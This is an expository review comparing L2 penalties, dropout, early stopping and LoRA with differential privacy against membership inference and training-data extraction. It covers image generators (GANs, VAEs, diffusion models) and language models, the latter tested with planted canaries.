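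Differential privacy limits memorisation for every record, however rare. Ignoring δ, it caps a record's memorisation score at (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1. A private model must therefore lose some accuracy on singletons, which Feldman uses to explain why private training hurts small subgroups most. The restriction loosens as a group grows. At ε = 1, ten patients with the same rare condition can together change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^10. The model can therefore learn the condition from the group, while the limit on memorising any one patient's record stays the same.

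## Experiments on image generators

Theory does not settle how well an L2 penalty or dropout protects a deep generator's training records, so researchers have tested this by attacking trained generators. They began with GANs and VAEs in 2017 and moved on to diffusion models in 2023. In most experiments, they split a public image set at random, train a generator on one part, and measure how well an attacker can pick the training images out of a mixture of both parts.

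### Dropout and added noise in GANs

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first membership attacks on generative models. The attacker has a set of candidate images and knows that n of them were in the training set. In the white-box version, the attacker also has a copy of the whole GAN, for example after a data breach. The attacker runs every candidate through the discriminator, sorts them by its score for how real they are, and labels the top n as members. This works because the discriminator is trained to give training images high scores, and if it overfits, it scores them higher than real images outside the training set.

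A black-box attacker sees only the images the target model generates. She trains her own GAN on them and ranks the candidates with its discriminator.

Accuracy here is the share of the attacker's n picks that are members, so guessing scores 10% when the training set is a random tenth of the candidates. Hayes and colleagues trained on a tenth of a set of 13,233 face photographs and a tenth of CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The white-box attack found every member in both sets, and the black-box attack scored 40% on the faces and 37% on CIFAR-10. On retina images from a diabetes dataset, where guessing scores 20%, the white-box attack scored 95% and the black-box attack 22%. The black-box score rose to 81% when the attacker already knew 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members.

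They then tried two regularisers on GANs trained on photographs of the 10 or the 500 people who appear most often in the face set. One was 50% dropout in every layer of the discriminator. The other was weight normalisation, which stores each group of weights as a length and a direction and trains the two separately. Unlike an L2 penalty, it does not penalise large weights. The table shows the white-box attack's gain over guessing, in percentage points.

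| Defence | 10 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 52 |
| Weight normalisation | 88 | 46 |
| Dropout, 50% | 70 | 23 |

The largest possible gain is probably close to 89 with 10 people and 52 with 500, since Hayes and colleagues report that the white-box attack on undefended GANs found nearly every member whatever the size of the training set. It is lower with 500 people because their photographs make up more of the candidates, so guessing succeeds more often. Dropout removed about a fifth of that gain with 10 people and more than half with 500. This suggests dropout protects better when there are more records, though two points from one dataset are weak evidence. Dropout also slowed training considerably, and weight normalisation often made it unstable.

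Hayes and colleagues tested differential privacy with a GAN that adds Gaussian noise inside the discriminator as it processes images, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients. They trained it on the 10-person set with δ = 10^-4. The white-box attack did no better than guessing at ε = 1.5 but reached 85% at ε = 28.3. The formal guarantee at ε = 28.3 puts practically no limit on the attack's accuracy, since e^28.3 is about two trillion. With so few photographs, this GAN could not be both private and useful, as the faces it generated at ε below 10 were very poor.

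Hayes and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, from 10% of the images to 90%. The black-box attack beat guessing by 40 to 55 percentage points on the smallest training sets and by almost nothing on the largest, while the white-box attack stayed near 100% throughout. Part of the black-box decline comes from the scoring, because when 90% of the candidates are members, guessing is right 90% of the time and no attack can beat it by more than 10 points. The white-box result is more informative because the discriminator still distinguished members from non-members at every size they tried.

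### Dropout against more data in VAEs

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019) give a cleaner comparison of a stronger regulariser with a larger training set in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models*. They trained VAEs on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and attacked them with Monte Carlo and reconstruction membership inference.

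The Monte Carlo attack needs only generated images, and relies on an overfitted generator producing many images close to its training records. The attacker generates N = 1,000,000 images g₁, g₂, … and gives each candidate x the score

score(x) = (1/N) · (number of gᵢ with d(gᵢ, x) ≤ r)

Here d is a distance between images, which Hilprecht and colleagues calculated after reducing each image to 40 numbers that capture its main features. They set r so that exactly half the candidates have at least one generated image within distance r, and the attacker labels those candidates as members. They write r as ε, but it is not a privacy budget, and none of their models were differentially private.

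The VAE reconstruction-error attack requires access to the model itself. The attacker encodes a candidate record, samples many codes from the resulting distribution, decodes them, and averages their distances from the original. A small average distance suggests that the record was in the training set, because the VAE is trained to reconstruct those records accurately.

Hilprecht and colleagues scored both attacks on 100 members and 100 non-members. In the single-record test, the attacker labels 100 of the 200 images as members. In the group test, she receives the members and the non-members as two separate sets and has to say which set was in the training data. Their example of such an attacker is a regulator who suspects that a company trained on a particular dataset illegally. Guessing scores 50% in both tests. Their paper reports dropout as the share of units kept, which the table converts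 to drop rates.

| Training images | Drop rate | Monte Carlo, single record | Monte Carlo, group | VAE reconstruction error, single record | VAE reconstruction error, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10% | 59.9% | 99.8% | 70.1% | 100% |
| 12,000 | 10% | 57.1% | 94.8% | 62.2% | 100% |
| 24,000 | 10% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 98.5% |
| 6,000 | 30% | 53.2% | 78.5% | 58.3% | 97.0% |
| 6,000 | 50% | 51.5% | 64.8% | 53.8% | 86.0% |

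Raising the dropout rate from 10% to 50% protected better against the VAE reconstruction-error attack than using four times the data. The attack's single-record accuracy was 53.8% with the higher dropout rate and 57.4% with the extra data. Against the Monte Carlo attack, the extra data did slightly better. Hilprecht and colleagues did not combine heavy dropout with the larger set, so the table does not show whether the two effects add up.

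Heavier dropout also blurred the generated digits, but blurring alone is not a sign of privacy. On a tenth of CIFAR-10, the VAE's images were too blurred to recognise any object, and the Monte Carlo attack barely beat guessing. Yet the reconstruction-error attack identified members with 98.5% accuracy, because the VAE had retained information about its training images that was not visible in its output.

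At the heaviest dropout, the group attack still succeeded 86% of the time, although the single-record attack was hardly better than guessing. By chance alone, the attacker's 100 picks would include 50 members on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. An average of 53.8 is just over one standard deviation higher, which is enough to put the true training set in the majority about 86% of the time. Differential privacy would not reliably stop this attack either, because its guarantee for 100 records together allows a factor of e^(100ε) instead of e^ε, which is no limit in practice even at ε = 1. Neither defence is designed to hide that a hospital's whole dataset was used, which is a different goal from protecting a single patient.

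### Diffusion models and the size of the training set

Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, trained the same kind of diffusion model on 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 photographs of faces. Their attack classed an image as a member of the training set if the model's error in predicting the noise was below a threshold. With a moderate amount of noise and a false positive rate of 10%, it identified all the members of the smallest set, over 65% of the middle one and about 15% of the largest. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators, fell from 57.9 to 34.3 to 24.1 as the training set grew. More data improved both privacy and image quality here, which agrees with theoretical work on when diffusion models start to memorise.

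At a false positive rate of 0.01%, however, the attack on the model trained on 30,000 faces did better than guessing at some noise levels. Small medical sets were as vulnerable as small face sets. A diffusion model trained on 1,000 retina images produced good synthetic scans, but a second attack, which used the probability the model assigns to each image, identified all the model's training images with no false positives.

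Hu and Pang also trained on the 1,000 faces with DP-SGD, at ε = 19.62 and δ = 0.0005. The attack's true positive rate fell from 100% to at most 15% at a false positive rate of 10%, but the FID rose from 57.9 to 393.9, so the images were useless. Training on 30,000 images instead of 1,000 had reduced the attack's success to a similar level with an FID of 24.1. DP-SGD also limits the exposure of the most unusual face, which a low average success rate does not, but at ε = 19.62 that limit is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. A model that has learned almost nothing about faces also has little to leak, so the fall in attack success is weaker evidence for DP-SGD than it appears.

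### Weak and strong attacks on the same defence

Results on small datasets had also made some older attacks seem more effective than they were. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, tried five of these attacks on a diffusion model trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. The five included the black-box attack from LOGAN, the Monte Carlo attack, and GAN-Leaks, which searches for the generator input that best reproduces a candidate. Of the attacks that use only generated images, LOGAN's was marginally effective and the rest largely failed. According to Duan and colleagues, one reason the attacks had done better in earlier tests is that those tests used at most a tenth of each dataset for training, which encourages overfitting.

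The SecMI attack uses the denoising process. The attacker adds noise to a candidate image by a fixed procedure, takes one more noising step and one denoising step back, and measures how far the result is from the image before those two steps. The distance tends to be smaller for members, the images used in training. SecMI reached an AUC of 0.88 and found 9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. A version that trains a neural network on the pattern of differences found 38%.

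Duan and colleagues then tested defences against overfitting. Flipping training images left to right at random, which developers of diffusion models do by default, reduced SecMI's AUC from 0.96 to 0.88. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, left it at 0.96. (The published table lists the 0.96 figures as success rates and lower figures as AUCs. An attack that is right 96% of the time on a balanced set must have an AUC of at least 0.92, so the two columns appear to be swapped in those rows.) The models failed to learn when trained with an L2 penalty, with DP-SGD, or with RandAugment, which distorts training images much more harshly. The model with the L2 penalty generated meaningless noise, though diffusion models can tolerate such a penalty, since later work trained them with one.

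An attacker with the model's weights can do much better than SecMI. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023; a different Pang) uses gradients instead of errors. For each candidate, the attacker computes how sensitive the model's loss is to each layer's weights, at ten noise levels. A trained model needs little adjustment for a record it has already fitted, so members tend to give smaller gradients. The attacker trains reference models on similar data and uses their gradients to train a classifier to recognise members. Two images with the same error can have different gradients, so gradients contain more information than the error alone.

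Pang and colleagues trained diffusion models on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared the gradient attack with one that uses only errors. Without a defence, the error attack had an AUC of 0.91 and the gradient attack 0.999. Random flips reduced the error attack to 0.54, close to guessing, but the gradient attack still had an AUC of 0.87. A developer who tested only the error attack would have concluded that flipping images solves the problem. Cutout hardly affected the gradient attack, which had an AUC of 0.98. DP-SGD and RandAugment reduced both attacks to about chance, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52. But Pang and colleagues don't report image quality alongside these scores, and Duan and colleagues had found that both methods stopped their model from learning.

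Training time also affects how well attacks work. Pang and colleagues quote a result from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes, Milad Nasr and others that recovered the Lotz photograph. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attack with reference models identified 5% of the training images after 200 passes through the data and 99% after 4,080 passes. Comparisons of defences therefore have to hold the length of training fixed, and a defence that slows learning may look protective simply because the model has fitted the data less.

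### L2 and DP-SGD side by side

In *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, Guo, Han and Wu (2026) make the most direct comparison of the two defences on diffusion models. They trained models on half of the CIFAR-10 training images, half of an unlabelled set of 100,000 natural images (STL-10), a set of celebrity faces (CelebA) and a set of 31,500 aerial and satellite images. They attacked each model with SecMI and the gradient attack of Pang and colleagues. For each adjustable defence, they chose a strength intended to keep image quality near that of the undefended model. The table shows the gradient attack's AUC, followed by the FID.

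| Defence | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA | Aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 / 18.2 | 0.82 / 20.6 | 0.63 / 46.6 | 0.71 / 23.5 |
| Cutout | 0.64 / 29.1 | 0.75 / 20.8 | 0.57 / 47.8 | 0.58 / 24.0 |
| L2 penalty | 0.56 / 27.2 | 0.53 / 31.2 | 0.50 / 54.9 | 0.54 / 38.8 |
| DP-SGD | 0.75 / 22.1 | 0.67 / 23.3 | 0.58 / 48.0 | 0.67 / 25.6 |
| Adaptive freezing | 0.62 / 17.7 | 0.64 / 20.1 | 0.52 / 46.4 | 0.53 / 22.2 |

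On all four datasets, models trained with the L2 penalty leaked less to the attacker than those trained with DP-SGD, but produced worse images. The table does not show which method would leak less at equal image quality, since a weaker penalty would leak more and DP-SGD with more noise would leak less. The L2 penalty added about 1% to computing time, while DP-SGD took two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

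Guo and colleagues give no ε for DP-SGD, but their results imply a minimum. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack identified 2.9% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Under the limit that differential privacy places on membership inference, the model's ε must have been at least about 3.4, the natural logarithm of 29, and was probably much higher. It is hard to judge how well DP-SGD protects a model without knowing the privacy budget. Differences in budget also explain how Pang and colleagues could find that DP-SGD reduced the same attack to guessing.

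The difference between the defences again depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the simpler version of SecMI gave similar AUCs for DP-SGD (0.56) and the L2 penalty (0.52), but the gradient attack gave 0.75 for DP-SGD and 0.56 for the L2 penalty.

Results transfer poorly from one experiment to another. Against the gradient attack on CIFAR-10, Cutout was almost useless in Pang and colleagues' experiment, which used 8,000 training images, but quite effective in Guo and colleagues', which used 25,000. The larger training set may explain the difference, but the model, length of training and attack settings could also have differed. Even without defences, SecMI's AUC on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images was 0.88 for Duan and colleagues and 0.74 for Guo and colleagues. Comparing the datasets in the table is also a poor test of scale, because they contain different kinds of images. CelebA, for instance, has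 low leakage but also the worst image quality of the four, and a model that fits its data loosely leaks less regardless of dataset size.

The last row of the table is Guo and colleagues' own method, a more targeted form of regularisation. Their reasoning is that a diffusion model may overfit an image badly at some noise levels and hardly at all at others, while a penalty on the weights acts on everything at once. The method has three steps:

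1. Split the training images into ten subsets and train normally for five epochs, recording how fast the error falls for each subset at each noise level.
2. Treat a fast fall as a sign of memorisation, and give those combinations of subset and noise level a higher chance of exclusion.
3. Train with 30% of the subsets excluded at each noise level, so that every noise level still has most of the data.

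This method gave better images than DP-SGD on every set and lower gradient-attack scores, but DP-SGD did slightly better against SecMI on STL-10. When Guo and colleagues let the attacker see which combinations the training had excluded, the attack's success rose but stayed below that on the undefended model. The method has no guarantee, so a better attack may still defeat it, and the comparison comes from its inventors. On Stable Diffusion 3, a large pretrained model fine-tuned on captioned photographs, the method lowered the gradient attack's AUC only from 0.68 to 0.65.

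These benchmark images are a poor substitute for a hospital's scans. The researchers draw members and non-members at random from the same collection and report results over all of them, which can hide a few fully exposed images. The true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, which Guo and colleagues report, is more useful, but it does not show which images are exposed or whether they are always the unusual ones. All these defence tests measured membership inference, not whether an L2 penalty or DP-SGD stops a diffusion model from copying its training images, as Stable Diffusion copied the Lotz photograph.

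### The same ε in a GAN and a diffusion model

Two models with the same ε and δ have the same formal limit on privacy leakage, but real attacks may come closer to that limit on one than on the other. Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) tested this on MNIST, with δ = 10^-5, in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*. Only a GAN's discriminator sees real images, so they applied DP-SGD to it alone, and the generator inherits its guarantee. They also trained an adaptive GAN, which varies the number of discriminator steps according to how well the discriminator spots fakes. Each attack used twenty reference models.

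| ε | AUC, GAN | AUC, adaptive GAN | AUC, diffusion | FID, GAN | FID, adaptive GAN | FID, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.74 | not tested | 0.75 | 5.1 | not tested | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 39.7 | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 101.8 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 183.2 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

The diffusion models leaked more at every privacy budget. At ε = 5 the adaptive GAN's images were nearly as good as the diffusion model's, and the attack on the GAN did no better than guessing. Attacks on all the private models were far less accurate than the formal limits allow. At ε = 1 the attack on the diffusion model was right 55% of the time, against a limit of 73%, and at ε = 10 it was right 58% of the time, against a limit of nearly 100%.

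Sebag and colleagues explain the gap through stability, meaning how little a model changes when one record is removed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Let β be the most that the loss on any image can change when one of the n training records is left out. If β is small, models trained with and without a record behave alike, and the gap between an attacker's true and false positive rates is at most a constant times β.
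2. With clipping length C and step size η, leaving out one record shifts the weights by at most ηC/n per step of DP-SGD on average.
3. Over T steps this gives β ≤ 2LCηT/n, where L measures how steeply the loss responds to the weights.
4. L is larger for diffusion models, because their training loss multiplies the squared error at noise level σ by (σ² + s²)/(σs)², where s is the typical spread of pixel values. If s is 0.5, this weight is 8 at σ = 0.5 and 404 at σ = 0.05. Diffusion models also usually train for more steps.

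The bound shrinks as 1/n, so it also predicts that leakage falls as the dataset grows. It is a weak explanation of the gap, because a higher upper bound for diffusion models does not mean that they leak more. Step 2 also assumes that two training runs take identical steps whenever the missing record is not in the batch. But once the two models' parameters differ, the other records also produce different gradients, and in a deep network the difference can grow. The weights in step 4 are unnecessary, because the attack score in the theorem is the unweighted error, and the same assumptions limit its change directly.

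Some of the gap may also reflect a difference in the attacks. Sebag and colleagues attacked the diffusion models with a likelihood-ratio test, a strong method that compares each image's loss under models trained with and without that image. For the GANs they trained a simpler classifier on the discriminator's scores. GANs trained on MNIST are also unusually hard to attack. Hilprecht and colleagues found that LOGAN's white-box attack did no better than guessing on a GAN trained on 6,000 MNIST digits, but was 97.6% accurate on one trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10. The two kinds of model could rank differently on more detailed images.

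The GAN's advantage may be larger than these figures indicate, because the attack on it needs the discriminator's scores, and a hospital can publish the generator and delete the discriminator. The attack on a diffusion model uses the denoising network, which also generates the images, so anyone who receives the model can run the attack.

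## Secrets planted in language models

The tests on image generators mostly averaged an attack's success over many ordinary pictures. Researchers who study language models often plant one unusual record, called a canary, in the training text instead and measure how much of it the model retains. The canary stands in for a secret that appears in a single record, such as a card number in one email. In the best-known experiment, an L2 penalty and dropout left the canary fully memorised, while DP-SGD left almost no trace of it, even at privacy budgets that give no meaningful guarantee. Newer tests on larger models support much of this, but they also show that very slight noise can fail against a better test.

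### How a canary measures memorisation

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small language model on five megabytes of financial news. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. It had 600,000 parameters and predicted one character at a time. The researchers added a line such as "The random number is 281265017" to the text and trained until the error on held-out text stopped falling. They then compared the probability the model gave this line with the probability it gave the same line containing each other nine-digit number. In one run, the planted number ranked first out of a billion possibilities, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

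Exposure turns that ranking into a score in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

A four-digit PIN used as a canary has 10,000 possible values. If the model ranks the true PIN 5,000th, the exposure is 13.3 − 12.3 = 1 bit, which is typical for a model that never saw it. At rank 100 the exposure is 6.6 bits, and at rank 1 it is 13.3, the maximum. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. An unseen secret has an exposure of at least x bits by chance with probability 2^(−x), so 3 bits from one canary is weak evidence of memorisation and 10 bits is strong evidence.

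A nine-digit canary has a maximum exposure of 29.9 bits. Scoring a billion alternatives is slow, so Carlini and colleagues usually scored a sample, fitted a smooth curve to the scores and estimated how many alternatives would score better than the canary. The estimated exposure can exceed 29.9 bits when the canary scores far better than the rest.

An attacker can recover a secret that has high exposure. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search that builds the number digit by digit and always extends the most probable partial number first. It found a fully memorised canary in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. With nine-digit canaries, the search always succeeded above an exposure of 33 and never below 31, so extraction becomes possible at roughly 30 bits, when the canary ranks as the most probable candidate. They also trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the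 bankrupt energy company, and the search recovered three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they examined.

### L2 penalties, dropout and early stopping

On the full corpus, the LSTM was too small to overfit, so an L2 penalty changed neither its error on new text nor the canary's exposure. Carlini and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 5% of the corpus, where the model did overfit. The penalty reduced the overfitting but did not change the exposure.

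Dropout did not produce a statistically significant reduction in exposure either, in tests with ten models trained at each drop rate from 0% to 90%, and rates above 30% made the models worse on new text. Quantising the model to 8 bits, which rounds every weight to one of 256 values, shrank it to about a third of the size of the compressed training text. Its error rose only from 1.18 to 1.19, and the canary remained the most probable number.

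Early stopping, which ends training when the error on new text is lowest, would have been the worst choice for privacy. On the 5% sample, that error was lowest after ten passes through the data, which was also when exposure peaked. Exposure fell slightly afterwards, but the canary ranked first throughout. The model had begun to memorise long before the peak. In another run, on 10% of the corpus, exposure was already 3 bits after one pass and 8 after three.

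Regularisation probably fails to stop a model memorising a canary because nobody can infer a random number from the surrounding text, so the model can only reduce its error on that line by storing it. Storing one line takes very little of the model's capacity, and a penalty mild enough to leave the model useful probably won't prevent it. Feldman's long-tail argument explains why accurate models memorise rare records that help with later ones, but it doesn't explain why the LSTM memorised the canary, which doesn't help with any later record.

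This differs from the results on image generators, where heavier dropout made the VAE of Hilprecht and colleagues much harder to attack, but the two experiments measured different things. Hilprecht and colleagues measured an average over ordinary digits, which the VAE had fitted only somewhat better than digits it had never seen, and dropout can narrow a small gap like that. Exposure concerns a single string, which the model either stores or does not. The same dropout could therefore lower the average and still leave the rarest record exposed, although the two experiments do not prove this, because they also used different models.

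A much larger dataset reduced exposure. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on about a billion sequences. A canary that appeared only once had negligible exposure, and one that appeared 10,000 times reached only about 10 bits. They attribute the low values partly to training that made far fewer passes over the data than is usual with a small corpus.

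### Clipping with very little noise

Carlini and colleagues then trained the LSTM with DP-SGD for 100 passes over the full corpus, which contained a single copy of the canary. They set δ to 10^-9 and the clipping length to 10. Most runs used RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Exposure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp, no privacy | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
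| Plain SGD, no privacy | none | 1.86 | 9.5 |
| RMSProp with DP | 10^9 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| RMSProp with DP | 2 × 10^8 | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| RMSProp with DP | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| RMSProp with DP | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| RMSProp with DP | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| RMSProp with DP | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| Plain SGD with DP | no finite value | 2.11 | 3.6 |

The search extracted the canary only from the non-private RMSProp model. The highest value under DP was 3.6 bits, which an unseen number would reach about 8% of the time, so none of the private models shows clear memorisation. However, all seven values are above 1, which may be a faint trace of the canary, or the models may have favoured this number even without seeing it.

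Poor learning does not explain the result, though it might for some of the private image generators. The non-private model trained with plain SGD had a much higher test loss than the private model at ε = 10^9, and still had an exposure of 9.5 bits. The private model's loss was only 8% above that of the best non-private model at ε = 10^9, but 44% above it at ε = 0.65. Most of the loss in quality therefore came from adding more noise than was needed to pass the canary test.

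Clipping probably provides most of the protection when the noise is this slight. The canary's nine random digits stay hard to predict while the rest of the text becomes easy, so the canary's gradient stays long and ordinary training takes a large step towards it on every pass. Clipping shortens that gradient to length C. The model can still learn a common phrase, because if 50 sequences push the weights the same way, their clipped gradients add up to 50C, while the canary contributes at most C. Carlini and colleagues also saw exposure jump after each batch that contained the canary and then drift downwards during the batches that did not, so a smaller jump is more likely to be forgotten before the next pass. They did not run RMSProp with clipping and no noise, so their experiment does not show how much protection the noise adds.

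The formal ε is enormous in these runs because it covers a far stronger attacker than the exposure test does, which uses only the finished model's probabilities. This attacker sees every step of training, knows every other record, and may be targeting a record whose gradient points in a direction that no other record shares. The privacy loss then adds up over 100 training passes.

At moderate budgets the guarantee does cover this kind of secret. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, derive a rule for an attacker who may make m guesses. Pure ε-differential privacy keeps her chance of success below τ (for any τ up to one half) if the secret's unpredictability in bits is at least

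ε · log₂ e + log₂(m/τ)

Differential privacy guarantees at most a 1% chance of guessing nine random digits in one attempt if ε is no more than about 16. For a four-digit PIN, the limit is about 4.6. The run at ε = 5.26 therefore had a guarantee against extraction of the nine-digit number (its δ of 10^-9 adds almost nothing to the risk). The runs at ε = 89 and above had no such guarantee, so the evidence for their protection is purely experimental.

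That evidence is narrow because it comes from one canary, one small model and a fixed test that nobody adapted to the defence. The canary was in one record, although the model saw it 100 times. A secret that appears in several records has weaker protection, as does a patient with several scans. The exact limit that Che and colleagues calculate for copies is only somewhat better than multiplying ε by the number of copies. Researchers have since tried DP-SGD with very large ε on classifiers too, under more demanding tests.

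### Fine-tuning on small private datasets

Few organisations with a small private dataset now train a language model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune a model already trained on public text, which means continuing its training on their own records. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. LoRA needs fewer computing resources, and because it trains far fewer parameters, one might also expect it to memorise less.

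Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, fine-tuned two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on 36,718 Wikipedia samples. About 92 of the samples (0.25%) were copies of a sentence containing a secret code. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the maximum exposure, despite early stopping. Adding DP cut exposure sharply even at ε = 50, and smaller budgets reduced it only modestly further. With 92 copies, ε = 50 gives no meaningful guarantee for the code, so the early finding about loose budgets holds here for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The exposure values are not comparable with those of Carlini and colleagues, because Du and colleagues ranked the code against 1,000 texts that the model itself generated, which caps exposure at about 10 bits.

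*Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that the exposure of a six-digit number repeated ten times was close to the 19.9-bit maximum without DP and much lower with it.

A more careful comparison casts doubt on how much of these reductions comes from DP. In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) fine-tuned four models of one to three billion parameters on 3,200 artificial records of computer security scans. The records included 20 canaries, such as network addresses and machine names, each repeated ten times. The researchers ranked each canary among 100 similar alternatives, so exposure can reach at most 6.7 bits and averages about 1.4 for an unseen canary. All models used LoRA with 5% dropout.

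| Model | Batches of 4 | Batches of 32, 4-bit weights | The same, with DP at ε = 8 | The same, with DP at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Nearly all of the reduction in memorisation of the canaries came with the larger batches and coarser weights that usually accompany DP-SGD. Adding the privacy mechanism made no statistically significant difference. Gemma and VaultGemma had no memorisation left to remove, but some remained in Qwen and Llama even at ε = 2. Google had pre-trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, but this did not protect records added afterwards.

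Kapelinski and Kreutz attribute the drop to fewer weight updates, about 300 instead of 2,400. When they stopped ordinary training after 300 updates, the drop was almost exactly the same on average. But with batches of four, 300 updates cover only 1,200 records, so this check also meant that the model was trained on each canary about four times instead of 30. Carlini and colleagues had found the opposite effect of batch size. After the same number of passes, an LSTM with 200 units had an exposure of 9.0 with batches of 16 and 32.5 with batches of 128, although larger batches meant fewer updates. Their models all learned the text about equally well, whereas the security models learned little and did worse at rating the severity of vulnerabilities than a rule that always answers "medium". This makes the security models a poor test of any defence. In other comparisons, though, a difference in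 batch size or learning rate can still be mistaken for an effect of privacy.

Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025) claim in *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that LoRA protects almost as well as DP-SGD. They planted a five-digit number ten times in a set of customer-service dialogues. Full fine-tuning gave the highest exposure and DP-SGD the lowest. LoRA stayed close to DP-SGD for most of the training, then leaked more, especially in the larger models. They argue that LoRA limits each record's influence because restricting a gradient to fewer directions cannot make it longer. This holds for a single step, but without noise it guarantees no more than an L2 penalty does. The training settings also differed between methods. The LoRA runs used batches twice as large as full fine-tuning, and the DP-SGD runs used a fifth of the learning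 rate.

Other studies found no protection from LoRA. It did not lower the maximum exposure that Du and colleagues measured, and *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that after 20 passes, models trained with LoRA memorised the ID numbers attached to people's names about as much as models trained without it. Repetition may explain much of the disagreement. The secret could appear up to 920 times in ten passes in Du and colleagues' experiments, and it appeared ten times per pass in those of Das and colleagues. LoRA's small correction to the weights seems to slow memorisation without preventing it.

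Recent evidence on dropout and weight decay comes from membership inference instead of canaries. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested both, along with DP, on the language model Llama-2 with three datasets (news, assistant conversations and medical questions). Without a defence, the best attack had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78.

- A drop rate of 95% in the LoRA layers lowered the AUC by up to 0.15 and hardly affected quality.
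- Weight decay changed the AUC by less than 0.01 at every strength. It also changed the error on held-out text by at most 0.003, so the penalty was probably too weak to alter the model much.
- DP at ε = 10 brought the AUC down to between 0.52 and 0.54. The held-out error rose by 4% to 15%, and training took between 7 and 31 times as long.

Dropout lowers average memorisation across ordinary records, as it did for image generators. These results don't show that it would protect a canary, and the security models memorised their canaries even with a little dropout.

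The finding on early stopping has held up better. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters and found that word-for-word memorisation rose steeply in the first few passes, often well before the error on new text was lowest. Stopping did help when they based it on the overlap of short word sequences between the model's output and its training text, which rises before the model repeats whole passages. Adding a penalty on memorised word sequences to the training objective also reduced memorisation by up to 40%. Unlike L2 or dropout, both methods target memorisation directly, but neither gives a guarantee.

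### Stronger tests of slight noise

Planted random numbers may be too easy a test for a private model. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) instead used passages generated by a language model as canaries, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B with LoRA, clipping and a noise multiplier of about 0.004. Each canary appeared once, and the error on held-out text was close to that of non-private training. An attack still identified more than 75% of the planted passages at a false positive rate of 25%. The attack did not reach that level with any other kind of canary tested, so a developer who used only those would have underestimated the leak. This is compatible with the LSTM experiment, because slight noise can block extraction and still leave membership detectable.

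Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, also report substantial leakage under DP. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open research model, on two datasets unlike its pre-training text. At ε = 8, their strongest membership attack had an average AUC of 0.64 against LoRA and 0.77 against full fine-tuning, while a simpler attack scored 0.51 against both. At ε = 0.1, no attack should exceed an AUC of about 0.525, yet the strongest attack averaged 0.61. Either the training did not meet the stated privacy budget, or the attack's score reflects something besides the private model's leakage, such as the way they built the reference model. The same problem could have inflated the results at ε = 8.

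The measured memorisation of a canary also depends on how the researcher plants it. According to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a canary with few copies that appears very late in training can show more memorisation than one with many more copies that appears earlier. Adding more canaries can sharply increase the measured memorisation of the others, and the wording around the secret also matters. An exposure score from one arrangement is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model memorises a real secret, whose position and number of copies nobody chose.

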